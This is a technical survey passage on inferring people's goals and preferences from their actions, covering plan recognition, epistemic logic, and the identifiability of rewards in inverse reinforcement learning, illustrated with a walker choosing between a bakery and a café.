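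Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents’ Actions*, shows how much these assumptions affect what an observer can infer. Lang's observer watches someone follow part of a plan and asks which goals would make those steps part of a good plan. In the main example, a walker starts at A on a map of nine places, A to I, and wants to reach one of them. The observer knows the map but not the destination.

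The walker goes to D. If they always take a shortest route, they must be heading for D, G or I. Under the weaker assumption that they never include steps they could simply leave out, other destinations are also possible. One is E, which they could reach through D and G, although the route through C is quicker.

Next the walker goes from D to C. No destination now fits the shortest-route assumption, because C was one step from A and the walker took two. The observer could conclude that the walker is less rational than they thought, or use a more forgiving test that Lang proposes, which applies only to the latest step. By that test, going from D to C makes sense for someone who now wants to reach C or E.

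The weaker assumption can fit very different people. The walker may not mind long routes, or may prefer short ones but fail to find them. Or they may be choosing the route that takes the least effort, when the observer doesn't know how much effort each road takes. All three explanations lead the observer to consider the same set of plans, although the first is about the walker's tastes, the second about their mistakes and the third about the observer's ignorance.

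The observer must also decide whether the walker reconsiders along the way. Suppose the observer knows that the walker wants to reach E by a shortest route, but the walker has gone to F, which is in the wrong direction. If the walker replans at each step, the observer should expect them to go back to A. If the walker makes one plan and sticks to it, the observer can't predict anything, because no shortest plan starts by going to F.

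Lang also considers an observer who knows neither the goal nor the beliefs and looks for combinations of the two that fit the person's actions. In an adapted version of one of Lang's examples, someone checks the downstairs light, sees that it is on, and then flips the upstairs switch. They may have thought the upstairs light was off and wanted both on, or thought it was on and wanted only the downstairs one on. Lang assumes that beliefs may be incomplete but are never false, so an observer who had seen the upstairs light beforehand could tell which explanation was right.

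### Plans based on false beliefs

People's beliefs are often false. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by including what the observer believes about the other person's beliefs. The observer has a list of possible goals and a record of the person's actions, and looks for a goal and a plan that fit those actions. The paper shows how existing software for planning with beliefs can do the search.

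In an example from Shvo and colleagues, Alice buys a cake to take to a party but has the wrong address. They call her plan *ill-formed* because it works according to her own beliefs but not the observer's. A plan is *incoherent* if it wouldn't achieve the supposed goal even according to the beliefs the observer attributes to her. For example, if she threw the cake away after buying it, the observer could hardly go on thinking she meant to bring it to the party.

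A helpful observer can use this distinction to decide what to do. If Alice's plan is ill-formed, they can give her the right address. If it seems incoherent, they should question their own understanding of her, perhaps by asking her what she is doing. An observer who doesn't know she has the wrong address may think her walk across town makes no sense, even though it makes sense to her.

Shvo and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the observer's picture of Alice's beliefs is *adequate*. The picture is adequate if, for every candidate goal and every plan that fits the observations, the plan achieves the goal according to the picture exactly when it does so according to her actual beliefs. This requires the observer to know a lot about Alice's beliefs while still trying to work out her goal.

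Goals can also be about what other people believe. Alice may hide the cake in a dark bag because she wants to surprise her friend Eve. If the observer considers only goals about where the cake should end up, none of them explains the bag.

Beliefs are harder to handle over time because people often learn something from the action itself. In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger describe a robot, Rob, who sees that Hanna is about to put the contents of a sugar dispenser into her coffee. Rob knows the dispenser contains salt. Hanna expects the coffee to be sweet, but she will know it is salty once she takes a sip.

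Their models therefore have two relations. One ranks the outcomes by how plausible they seem to Hanna beforehand, and the other links outcomes she won't be able to tell apart afterwards. She *expects* whatever is true in the outcomes that seem most plausible beforehand. What she will *believe* afterwards depends on which outcomes she still can't tell apart.

Suppose a woman takes a sip of coffee, not expecting it to be salty. An observer who wants to infer her preferences from this has to use what she expected before the sip. If the observer used what she knew afterwards, they might conclude that she likes salty coffee.

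The usual DEL formula for "she believes that this action will lead to that result" can be false even when she expects the result. In Bolander and Grosinger's example, Hanna thinks a coin is biased towards heads, so she expects heads. But the formula "Hanna believes that after the toss the coin shows heads" is false, because it requires heads in every possible outcome and tails is also possible. The same problem would come up at the junction if the person thought the café was probably open.

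Bolander and Grosinger start from known preferences and work out what advice to give, whereas our observer has to infer the preferences. In their example, Rob already knows that Hanna would hate salty coffee and has to decide what to tell her. He should mention the salt before she pours it, but he needn't correct her false belief that the car behind her house is red. Bolander and Grosinger prove that a computer can find something relevant to say, or determine that there is nothing, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

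### When the preference itself changes

So far the person's preference has stayed the same while the observer learned about it. Many logicians who combine DEL with preferences instead study how a preference changes. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is similar. A command can reorder someone's preferences in much the same way that news reorders their beliefs. But if someone goes to the bakery on Monday and the café on Tuesday, it matters whether the observer has learned more about one preference or has seen the preference change.

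Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, builds logics for changes of this kind, including those that follow from a change of belief. Liu takes an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in which someone prefers claret to hock because a doctor has said that claret is better for their stomach. New medical advice could reverse this preference, but it needn't affect someone who prefers claret for its taste. An observer who sees both people order claret can't tell which of them the advice would affect. Liu leaves aside how preferences show up in action, so these logics also lack the link between the two.

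Choices can change even when the ranking of outcomes does not. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) discusses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the options are described by how many people survive, and the gamble when they are described by how many die.

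On Chang's account, people rank the outcomes the same way under either wording, with 600 survivors best and none worst, but the wording affects how they compare sets of outcomes. Talk of survivors leads them to compare the worst outcomes, which favours the certain programme, and talk of deaths leads them to compare the best ones, which favours the gamble. Chang proves that, in general, changes in how people compare sets can't be reduced to changes in how they rank single outcomes.

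An observer who saw only the two choices could still explain them by a change in the person's ranking of outcomes. The observer could suppose that the person compares worst outcomes both times but has come to think that saving nobody is better than saving 200 people. This explanation fits the choices, and we would reject it only because of what we already know about people.

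## How much does optimal behaviour reveal about a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a link between what a person wants and what they do, which standard dynamic epistemic logic lacks. Here we assume the simplest link, that the person always chooses optimally. We also assume that the observer knows the map, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the person's whole policy, including what they would do in places they never visit. Even then, the reward is not identifiable, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. But the set of rewards consistent with the policy has a simple description, which shows exactly what the observer has learned.

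### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a test for whether a reward fits a policy. The reward depends only on the state, so R is a column vector with one entry per state, and the person receives R(s) whenever they are in state s. For each action a, the matrix P_a has a row for each state, which lists the probability of moving to each next state under a. To keep the notation short, we relabel the actions in each state so that the one the person takes is always called a1.

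Let V be the column of returns from always taking a1. The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever a1 leads:

V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so it adds up how often the person can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less.

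Now suppose the person takes a different action a once and then goes back to a1. Their returns would be R + γP_a V. By a standard result of Richard Bellman's, a policy is optimal exactly when no such one-off switch gives a higher return from any state. So we need R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V. The R and the γ drop out, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, also shows, and substituting for V gives the condition:

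(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The inequality has to hold in every row, so there is one inequality for each state and each action the person doesn't take there.

In the junction example, this condition constrains the reward very little. From the bakery, the café and home, every action leads to the same place, so those rows only require that 0 ≥ 0. From the junction, one turn leads to the bakery and the other to the café, and both lead home afterwards, so the remaining row requires that R(bakery) ≥ R(café). The observer therefore has one inequality for four unknown rewards, and R(junction) and R(home) could be anything.

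A perfect chooser who sometimes turned each way would reveal more. Both turns would have to be optimal, so R(bakery) would have to equal R(café). It wouldn't matter how often they turned each way. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that all that counts is whether the person ever takes an action, because a perfect chooser takes it only if it is optimal. (With softmax choosers, the frequencies are informative too.)

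### A cone of rewards

If R passes the test, so does R multiplied by any positive number, and if two rewards pass, so does their sum. The rewards that pass therefore form a convex cone, which we can picture as a wedge spreading out from the zero reward. The zero reward always passes because 0 ≥ 0.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the cone geometrically. Each policy has a list of the shares of discounted time the person spends on each state-action pair. Treated as points, the lists for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the optimal policies are the points of the solid that lie furthest in that direction. A corner is the furthest point in a range of directions, and this range is the cone. The person who always turns left is at a corner, while someone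 who turns both ways is partway along an edge, which is furthest in fewer directions.

The zero reward belongs to every cone, so no observation can exclude it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that any method guaranteed to recognise people who care about nothing would have to misjudge a bakery lover who behaves the same way. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it is right about everyone who cares about something.

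### Where the ambiguity comes from

The rewards in the cone can differ from the true one in several ways. Adding a constant c to the reward in every state adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return, so comparisons between returns stay the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number only changes the unit, like switching from dollars to cents. Amin and Singh regard both differences as superficial and remove them by rescaling every reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

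Adding the constant leaves optimal behaviour unchanged only if the person keeps receiving it forever. The person who dislikes both shops (−1 for the bakery, −2 for the café) would go straight home for 0 if there were a third road. If we add 2 to every step but leave the reward for staying at home at 0, going straight home returns 2, and going by way of the bakery returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The person now goes by way of the bakery, because they receive the bonus twice on the longer route.

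Other changes to the reward make no difference to behaviour because they leave the same action best. If R(bakery) is 1 and R(café) is 0, the person would still turn left if R(café) rose to 0.99 or fell to −1,000. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* that we can conclude that an observed action is optimal, but we can't tell how much worse the alternatives are.

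### Potential shaping

The least obvious changes move reward from one step of a path to another. Here we attach rewards to transitions again. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, potential shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. They had a practical use in mind, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes. Engineers add such terms to help a machine learn faster when its real reward is rare or late. If the machine learns to act optimally, an observer can't detect the added terms from its final behaviour.

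The proof takes a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, shaping adds this to the return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. So every path that starts at s₀ loses Φ(s₀) in total discounted reward. Since all policies lose the same amount from that state, the optimal policies stay optimal.

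For example, let the café have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to bakery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Junction to café | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bakery to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Café to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Turning left still returns 1. Turning right returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, as before.

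Someone with the shaped reward loves arriving at the café far more than arriving at the bakery, but hates leaving it by just enough to cancel this out. Someone with the original reward doesn't care about the café at all, so both people turn left every morning. Yet we would draw opposite conclusions from the two rewards about which shop the person is happier to walk into.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. For example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to every reward. But if the observer knows that nothing more happens once the person is home, the potential there has to be 0. A potential of 2 at home would subtract 0.2 for every further step the person stayed there. Skalse and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of shaping.

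Shaping is also the only term one can add to any reward, under any transition probabilities, without changing the optimal policies, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves. On certain maps, this remains true even if we already know which transitions are possible. Lowering the café's reward to −1,000, which isn't shaping, doesn't affect our bakery lover's optimal behaviour, but it would change the behaviour of somebody who preferred the café.

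Ng and Russell define rewards on states, which excludes the shaped reward in the table because both turns start from the junction and shaping changes the reward for only one of them. An observer can therefore avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the person cares only about places. But that assumption can be wrong, since many people enjoy arriving somewhere and dislike leaving. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes detect shaping from choices instead, by also observing a softmax chooser in a second, sufficiently different environment.

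### Picking one reward

Most early methods had to return a single reward, so they needed a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell suggested the *maximum margin*, which favours the reward that makes the person's actions look best compared with the alternatives. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following the person's policy afterwards. The rule maximises

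the sum over all states of [Q(s, a1) − the highest Q(s, a) among the other actions].

Scaling up the reward would increase the margin without limit, so the rule keeps every reward within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, to favour simple explanations.

At the junction, the margin is 0.9 × (R(bakery) − R(café)). If λ is below 0.9, the rule assigns a reward of 1 to the bakery, −1 to the café and 0 to everything else. This reward describes someone who hates the café as much as they love the bakery, even if the actual person is indifferent to the café. If λ is above 0.9, the penalty outweighs the margin and the rule assigns 0 everywhere. The person behaves the same way in both cases, so the results differ only because the programmer chose a different λ.

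*Feature matching* more explicitly abandons the goal of finding the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the smell of bread or the steepness of a road, with unknown weights. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals, where each total is the expected amount of that feature encountered over time, with later encounters discounted. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small.

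The result is a policy, or a mixture of policies, with nearly the same feature totals as the person's. If the totals match exactly, the returns match too, whatever the true weights are, even if the robot has inferred the wrong ones. For example, a robot that always turns left encounters as much bread as the person does, so it does equally well by the person's standards even if it has wrongly concluded that the person loves steep roads.

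More recent rules have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues warn that a program that searches for any reward that fits may return a uniform one, which doesn't distinguish the person's behaviour from anyone else's. One remedy they discuss, proposed by Lazzati and Metelli, is to use a central point of the set of rewards that fit. If we limit the rewards on states to between −1 and 1 and average all those that fit the left turn, we get 1/3 for the bakery and −1/3 for the café. This average is a sensible summary of what the observer knows, but the person's actual reward might be very different.

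Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity doesn't matter when the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where they learned it. At this junction, then, any of these rules works if it avoids the zero reward.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Metelli and Ramponi's group took the alternative of returning all the rewards that fit, which they call the *feasible reward set*. On their account, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm is a function that picks one member of this set, and we can study the set without choosing an algorithm. Ng and Russell's condition defines the set by a test. Metelli and colleagues give a recipe for its members, with rewards attached to pairs of state and action:

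r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − ζ(s, a).

V can be any function of states, and ζ is 0 for actions the person takes and 0 or more for the others. The V terms are potential shaping of the zero reward, with potential −V. ζ(s, a) is what the person would lose by taking action a once in state s. So every reward that fits the behaviour is made up of penalties for the actions the person avoids, plus shaping.

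The walk has five rewards: one for each turn, one for leaving each shop and one for staying at home. The recipe has five free numbers, the four values of V and the penalty ζ for turning right. From the left turn, the observer learns nothing about V and only that ζ isn't negative. The penalty is 1 for the person who likes the bakery, 100 for the one who likes it a hundred times as much, and 0.9 for the one who only enjoys the walk home from it.

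### How many observations it takes

We have assumed that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the policy. In practice they have to estimate both, so the feasible set they compute is also an estimate. Metelli and colleagues measure its accuracy by its *Hausdorff distance* from the true feasible set, which is small when every reward in each set is close to some reward in the other.

The rewards that fit a person's full behaviour must be compared in both directions with the rewards that fit what an observer has seen. Suppose a person who always chooses optimally turns left on some days and right on others, but the observer has seen only left turns. Every reward that fits the full behaviour makes the two turns equally good, so it also fits the observations. But the observations also fit rewards that make turning right terrible, and these are far from any reward that fits the full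 behaviour. To rule them out, the observer has to find every action the person takes.

The main result concerns tasks with S states, A actions and H steps. The observer can query any state, action and step, and sees where the action leads and what the person would do there. To get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of queries must in the worst case grow as

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

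If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the H³ factor becomes H². Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of queries needed. Querying everything equally often achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

In one of the hard cases behind the bound, several roads leave a square. Each is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad place, except for one that is slightly more likely to lead to the good one. The person takes a different road. A reward that fits must explain why the person did not take the exceptional road, so the observer has to find out which road it is. The extra S arises because the observer must be accurate about every reward in the set at once, including the one most sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities.

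Two bounds that grow at the same rate can still differ enormously in practice. Suppose a town has ten places, two actions, twelve steps and unchanging probabilities, with rewards between −1 and 1. For an error of at most 0.1 with δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 2,100 queries on average, while the guarantee for the plain strategy requires about 290 million. The theory shows how the task gets harder as the town grows, but it is little help in deciding how many mornings to watch.

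Assumptions that shrink the set can also make it harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues show that without further restrictions, a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in the set. This is no longer true if we assume that only places matter. To adapt their example, suppose the right-hand road leads to the bakery or the café with equal probability, and the left-hand road leads to the bakery with probability 0.51. A person who turns left must like the bakery at least as much as the café. If the observer estimates the probability as 0.49, they conclude the reverse. If the observer also allows for rewards on actions, they can suppose that the person slightly enjoys turning left, so the estimated set barely changes.

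Later work requires less of the observer, who may have only a fixed record of past behaviour. Such an observer can't query anything and may have no data about some roads. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports an upper bound of order H⁴S²C*/ε² for a closely related problem, where C* is larger when the record covers the relevant states poorly. In this situation, the same research group aims to estimate one set contained in the feasible set and another that contains it.

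All these bounds also grow with the number of states, which is a problem in an environment as large as a city. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) addresses this problem, which earlier algorithms for the feasible set could not handle. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) develops a way to score each reward by how far the person's behaviour would fall short of optimal under it, instead of only classifying rewards as fitting or not.

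Kim and colleagues use a similar idea for people who choose imperfectly. They assume that several people share the same true reward and that the observer knows a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible return. The observer keeps only the rewards that nobody's behaviour rules out. This set never grows as more people are added, and it is certain to shrink if a new person has a low enough limit and spends enough time on actions nobody has tried before. If the people are varied enough, the observer can come close to the set that a perfect chooser's behaviour would have given.

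Imperfect people can reveal something that one perfect chooser hides. Suppose two people have the same reward, one turns left and the other turns right, and each is at most 0.1 short of the best return. Then the two routes can't differ by more than 0.1, so the observer knows that the choice hardly matters to either person. A perfect chooser who always turned left would not reveal the size of the difference. But if the limit is wrong and the person who turned right was really 0.5 short, the observer has ruled out the true reward.

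## What do noisy choices reveal that perfect choices hide?

A perfect chooser who turns left every morning shows that left is better, but not by how much. Someone who usually turns left but sometimes turns right can show both, if the observer knows how the strength of their preference affects how often they turn right.

### Reading strength from frequency

The usual assumption is softmax choice. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

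π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / (the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/λ) over all actions b).

The number λ is called the *temperature*. At a high temperature the person chooses almost at random, and as λ approaches 0 they become a perfect chooser.

At the junction, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0. With λ = 1, the person turns left with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. The observer can recover the difference in value from the two probabilities. Dividing one by the other cancels their shared denominator, so the difference is λ times the logarithm of the odds, which here is log(0.731/0.269) = 1.

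Here are the four people from the first table again, now choosing with λ = 1.

| What the chooser is like | Value of left | Value of right | Left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the bakery | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Likes the bakery a hundred times as much | 100 | 0 | almost 100% |
| Dislikes both shops, the café more | −1 | −2 | 73.1% |
| Enjoys only the walk home from the bakery | 0.9 | 0 | 71.1% |

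The first two people are now easy to tell apart. The first and third still behave identically, because only the difference between the two values affects their choices.

Cao and colleagues point out another advantage of noise. A softmax chooser eventually takes every action, so someone who watches for long enough can learn both the policy and where each action leads, as long as the chooser can always get from any state to any other.

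Estimating the difference in value may take a long time, though. If the observer counts 73 left turns in 100 mornings, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference still runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. If the true difference were 10, the person would turn right about once in 22,000 mornings, or once in 60 years. Until the first right turn, the observer would know only that the preference was strong.

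*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Four times as many recordings therefore halve the error. When each action has only one possible result and the true reward is among the candidates, no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. But the paper measures the error by how much it affects behaviour, so a given squared error counts about 4,300 times less at our junction when the true difference is 10 than when it is 1. An observer could therefore meet the guarantee and still badly misjudge the size of a strong preference.

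### Which rewards fit a softmax policy

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit when the observer knows λ, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. They assume that the person gets a bonus for varying their choices, equal to λ times the *entropy* of the policy in each state. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for such a person is the softmax policy above, and the value of being in state s is

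V(s) = λ log(the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/λ) over all actions b).

This is a smoothed version of the highest Q. At the junction it equals log(e + 1) = 1.313, whereas a perfect chooser would get 1.

The sum inside V is also the denominator of the softmax formula, so π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Now take logarithms and write Q(s, a) as the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γE[V(s′)], the discounted average value of the next state. Rearranging gives

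r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Every reward that produces the policy must have this form. The theorem adds that any function v can take the place of V. To prove it, choose a v, define r by the formula, and let V be the value function that this reward really produces. We need to show that V = v. Let g = (V − v)/λ. Putting the reward into the definition of V gives

exp(g(s)) = the sum over actions a of π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

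The right-hand side is an average. If m is the lowest value of g, every term in the average is at least exp(γm), so m ≥ γm. Since γ is less than 1, m can't be negative. By the same argument, the highest value of g can't be positive. So g is 0 everywhere, V equals v, and the reward produces the policy we started with.

Switching from one v to another only adds a potential shaping term to the reward, so shaping is all that the observer can't determine. The observer can learn from a softmax chooser that the penalty for turning right is exactly 1, whereas a perfect chooser's choices are consistent with any penalty from 0 upwards.

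We can check this on the junction. The log probabilities of turning left and right are −0.313 and −1.313, and the log probability is 0 in the other states, where only one action is possible. If v is 1.313 at the junction and 0 elsewhere, the formula gives 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, which is the original reward. If we lower v at the café to −5, the reward for turning right becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for walking home from the café becomes −5. This is the shaped reward from the last section, so the person who loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it also turns left on 73.1 per cent of mornings. If we instead lower v at the junction by 2, the rewards for turning left and right become −1 and −2, which are those of the person who dislikes both shops.

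The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward equal to λ log π. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect make this choice by assuming that the probability of an action depends only on its immediate reward. Such a method treats the person as never looking ahead. Using it, we would conclude that the fourth person in the table likes turning left, when they actually enjoy the walk home afterwards.

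### Noise as what the observer can't see

Economists had met the same problem earlier, in work on *dynamic discrete choice*. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. A model in which Zurcher chooses perfectly based on mileage alone can't explain why he treated two buses with the same mileage differently. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher noticed things missing from the records, such as a strange noise from the engine.

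In these models, each action has a reward r(s, a) plus a random shock. The person sees the shocks before choosing and picks the action with the highest total, but the observer never sees the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The person turns left unless the shock for turning right exceeds the shock for turning left by more than 1, which has probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269. The choice probabilities are again those of softmax, although this person never makes a mistake.

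Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to recover differences in value from the log-odds. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that two rewards with the same choice probabilities can differ only by what machine-learning researchers call shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits them with the result that Cao and colleagues later stated for choosers with an entropy bonus. Kang also proves that the two models give the same behaviour for every reward when their units match, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

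Machine learning researchers arrived at softmax through feature matching, in which many policies can produce the right feature totals. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data, and this is a softmax policy. Rawat and Rust report that an early version correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of a held-out sample of taxi routes in Pittsburgh.

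Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and prefer to interpret the noise as unseen reasons. A third interpretation, which they find in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, is that the noise consists of mistakes. These interpretations can predict exactly the same choices at the junction but have different implications for what is good for the person.

Suppose the town closes the right-hand road, and an average morning is now worth 1 to the person. If the right turns were mistakes, the closure helps, because an average morning used to be worth 0.731. If the person had reasons for turning right, such as a friend waiting at the café, the closure hurts, because an average morning used to be worth 1.313, including the shocks.

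The readings can also predict different behaviour when there are later choices. Suppose there are two ways home from the café, each worth 0. Someone with changing reasons will take whichever way appeals more that day, so reaching the café has a value of log 2 = 0.693 before discounting, and they turn left on only 59.3 per cent of mornings. Someone who makes mistakes, but values each place as if they will choose perfectly from then on, gains nothing from the second way home and turns left on 73.1 per cent. An observer who sees 59.3 per cent and assumes mistakes will infer that the bakery is worth 0.38 more than the café, when the true difference is 1.

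### Fixing one action's reward

Economists usually add a *normalisation* to get a single reward out of the remaining group. In each state, they pick one action, the *anchor*, and treat its reward as known, often as 0. This supplies the one number per state that the policy does not determine.

Following Kang, let turning right be the anchor at the junction. Every other state has only one available action, which must be the anchor, so its reward is 0 and the bakery, the café and home all have value 0. Turning right is then worth 0 in total. Its probability, 0.269, must equal exp(0 − V), where V is the value of the junction, so V is 1.313. Turning left has probability 0.731, so it is worth 1.313 + ln 0.731 = 1.313 − 0.313 = 1.

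This gives the right answer for the person who likes the bakery. For the person who dislikes both shops it gives the same answer, which is wrong. The error shows up when the third road opens and leads straight home for a reward of 0:

| | Left | Right | Straight home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the normalised reward | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| What the person who dislikes both shops does | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

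Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. Every group of indistinguishable rewards contains exactly one with the anchors at 0, so the assumption never worsens the model's fit to the observed choices, and no observed choices can refute it. The resulting reward is the person's own if and only if the anchor's true reward is the one the observer gave it.

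Sometimes there is a good case for a particular anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any point, and someone who has stopped gets nothing more from the story, so it is reasonable to set the reward for stopping to 0. It is harder to justify setting the reward for walking into a café to 0.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, allow a more flexible normalisation, which fixes the average reward of several actions in each state. If a separate survey measured how much people enjoyed actions assigned to them at random, the observer could take that average from the survey and wouldn't need to assume it.

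An observer can also compare two policies without normalising the reward. Shaping cancels when both policies start from the same point, so the observer can use log π in place of the reward. At the junction, always turning left beats always turning right by −0.313 − (−1.313) = 1, and every other reward that fits the choices gives the same difference. The same method can predict what the person would do if an option disappeared, and van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for such estimates. The method stops working if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

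*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* instead shrinks the group by assuming, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. It trains a classifier to tell the person's behaviour from an imitator's, with one part that can represent the reward and another that can represent the shaping. In one test that Rawat and Rust mention, the learned reward still enabled a simulated four-legged ant to develop a new way of crawling after it lost the use of two legs. But Kang argues that even perfect training reveals only log π. Separating the reward from the shaping also requires actions whose results are certain and states that are connected in the right way.

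Two states are *linked* if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same place, or if a chain of such links connects them. According to Cao and colleagues, if each action's result is certain, a softmax policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Our junction doesn't meet this condition because home isn't linked to the bakery or the café. Those two are linked to each other, so the observer learns that being at the bakery is worth 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 more than being at the café, but home's reward could be anything.

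Newer estimation methods still need such assumptions. GLADIUS, which Kang and two colleagues introduced in 2025, uses neural networks to estimate rewards without first estimating the transition probabilities, but according to Rawat and Rust, it requires an anchor action in every state.

### Ranking the evidence

Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by the ambiguity they leave about the reward. One kind is at least as informative as another if it can distinguish every pair of rewards that the other can. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the action, which adds an ambiguity we haven't discussed yet.

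Suppose again that the left-hand road floods one day in ten. One person gets a reward of 1 for turning left wherever they end up. Another gets 10 if the flood sends them to the café and 0 if they reach the bakery. Both get 1 on average, so they turn left equally often, though the second person does so only in the hope of a flood. As Cao and colleagues note, in a fixed environment we can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average. Their theorem describes those averages, and we can't work out from the policy how the reward depends on the next state.

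These are four of the sources that Skalse and colleagues analyse, from least to most ambiguous.

| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Softmax choices between any two stretches of a walk | Only the rewards for steps that can never happen |
| The value Q of every action | How an action's reward divides among the possible next states |
| A softmax policy | The same, plus potential shaping |
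| Every optimal action in every state | All of the above, plus any other change that leaves the same actions best |

The first and third rows assume that the observer knows how noisy the choices are, and the second assumes that the observer knows the exact values. Nobody can observe the values directly, but the second row matters because many algorithms compute them as a step in inferring a reward.

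The first row is so informative because a stretch can be a single step. Suppose the observer asks people at the junction to choose between just the step to the bakery and just the step to the café. With the original reward, these steps are worth 1 and 0, so a person picks the bakery step 73.1 per cent of the time. With the shaped reward, they are worth 1 and 4.5, so a person picks the café step 97.1 per cent of the time. If the observer asks only about whole walks from the junction, the shaping cancels and both people choose with the same probabilities.

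Some sources cannot be ranked by how much they reveal about the reward. Comparisons of whole walks reveal how a reward divides among next states, because the person can see whether a walk included the flood, but they leave some shaping undetected. The values of actions reveal the shaping but not how the reward divides among next states. An observer choosing between the two would have to decide which ambiguity matters more for their purpose.

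### What the noise assumption contributes

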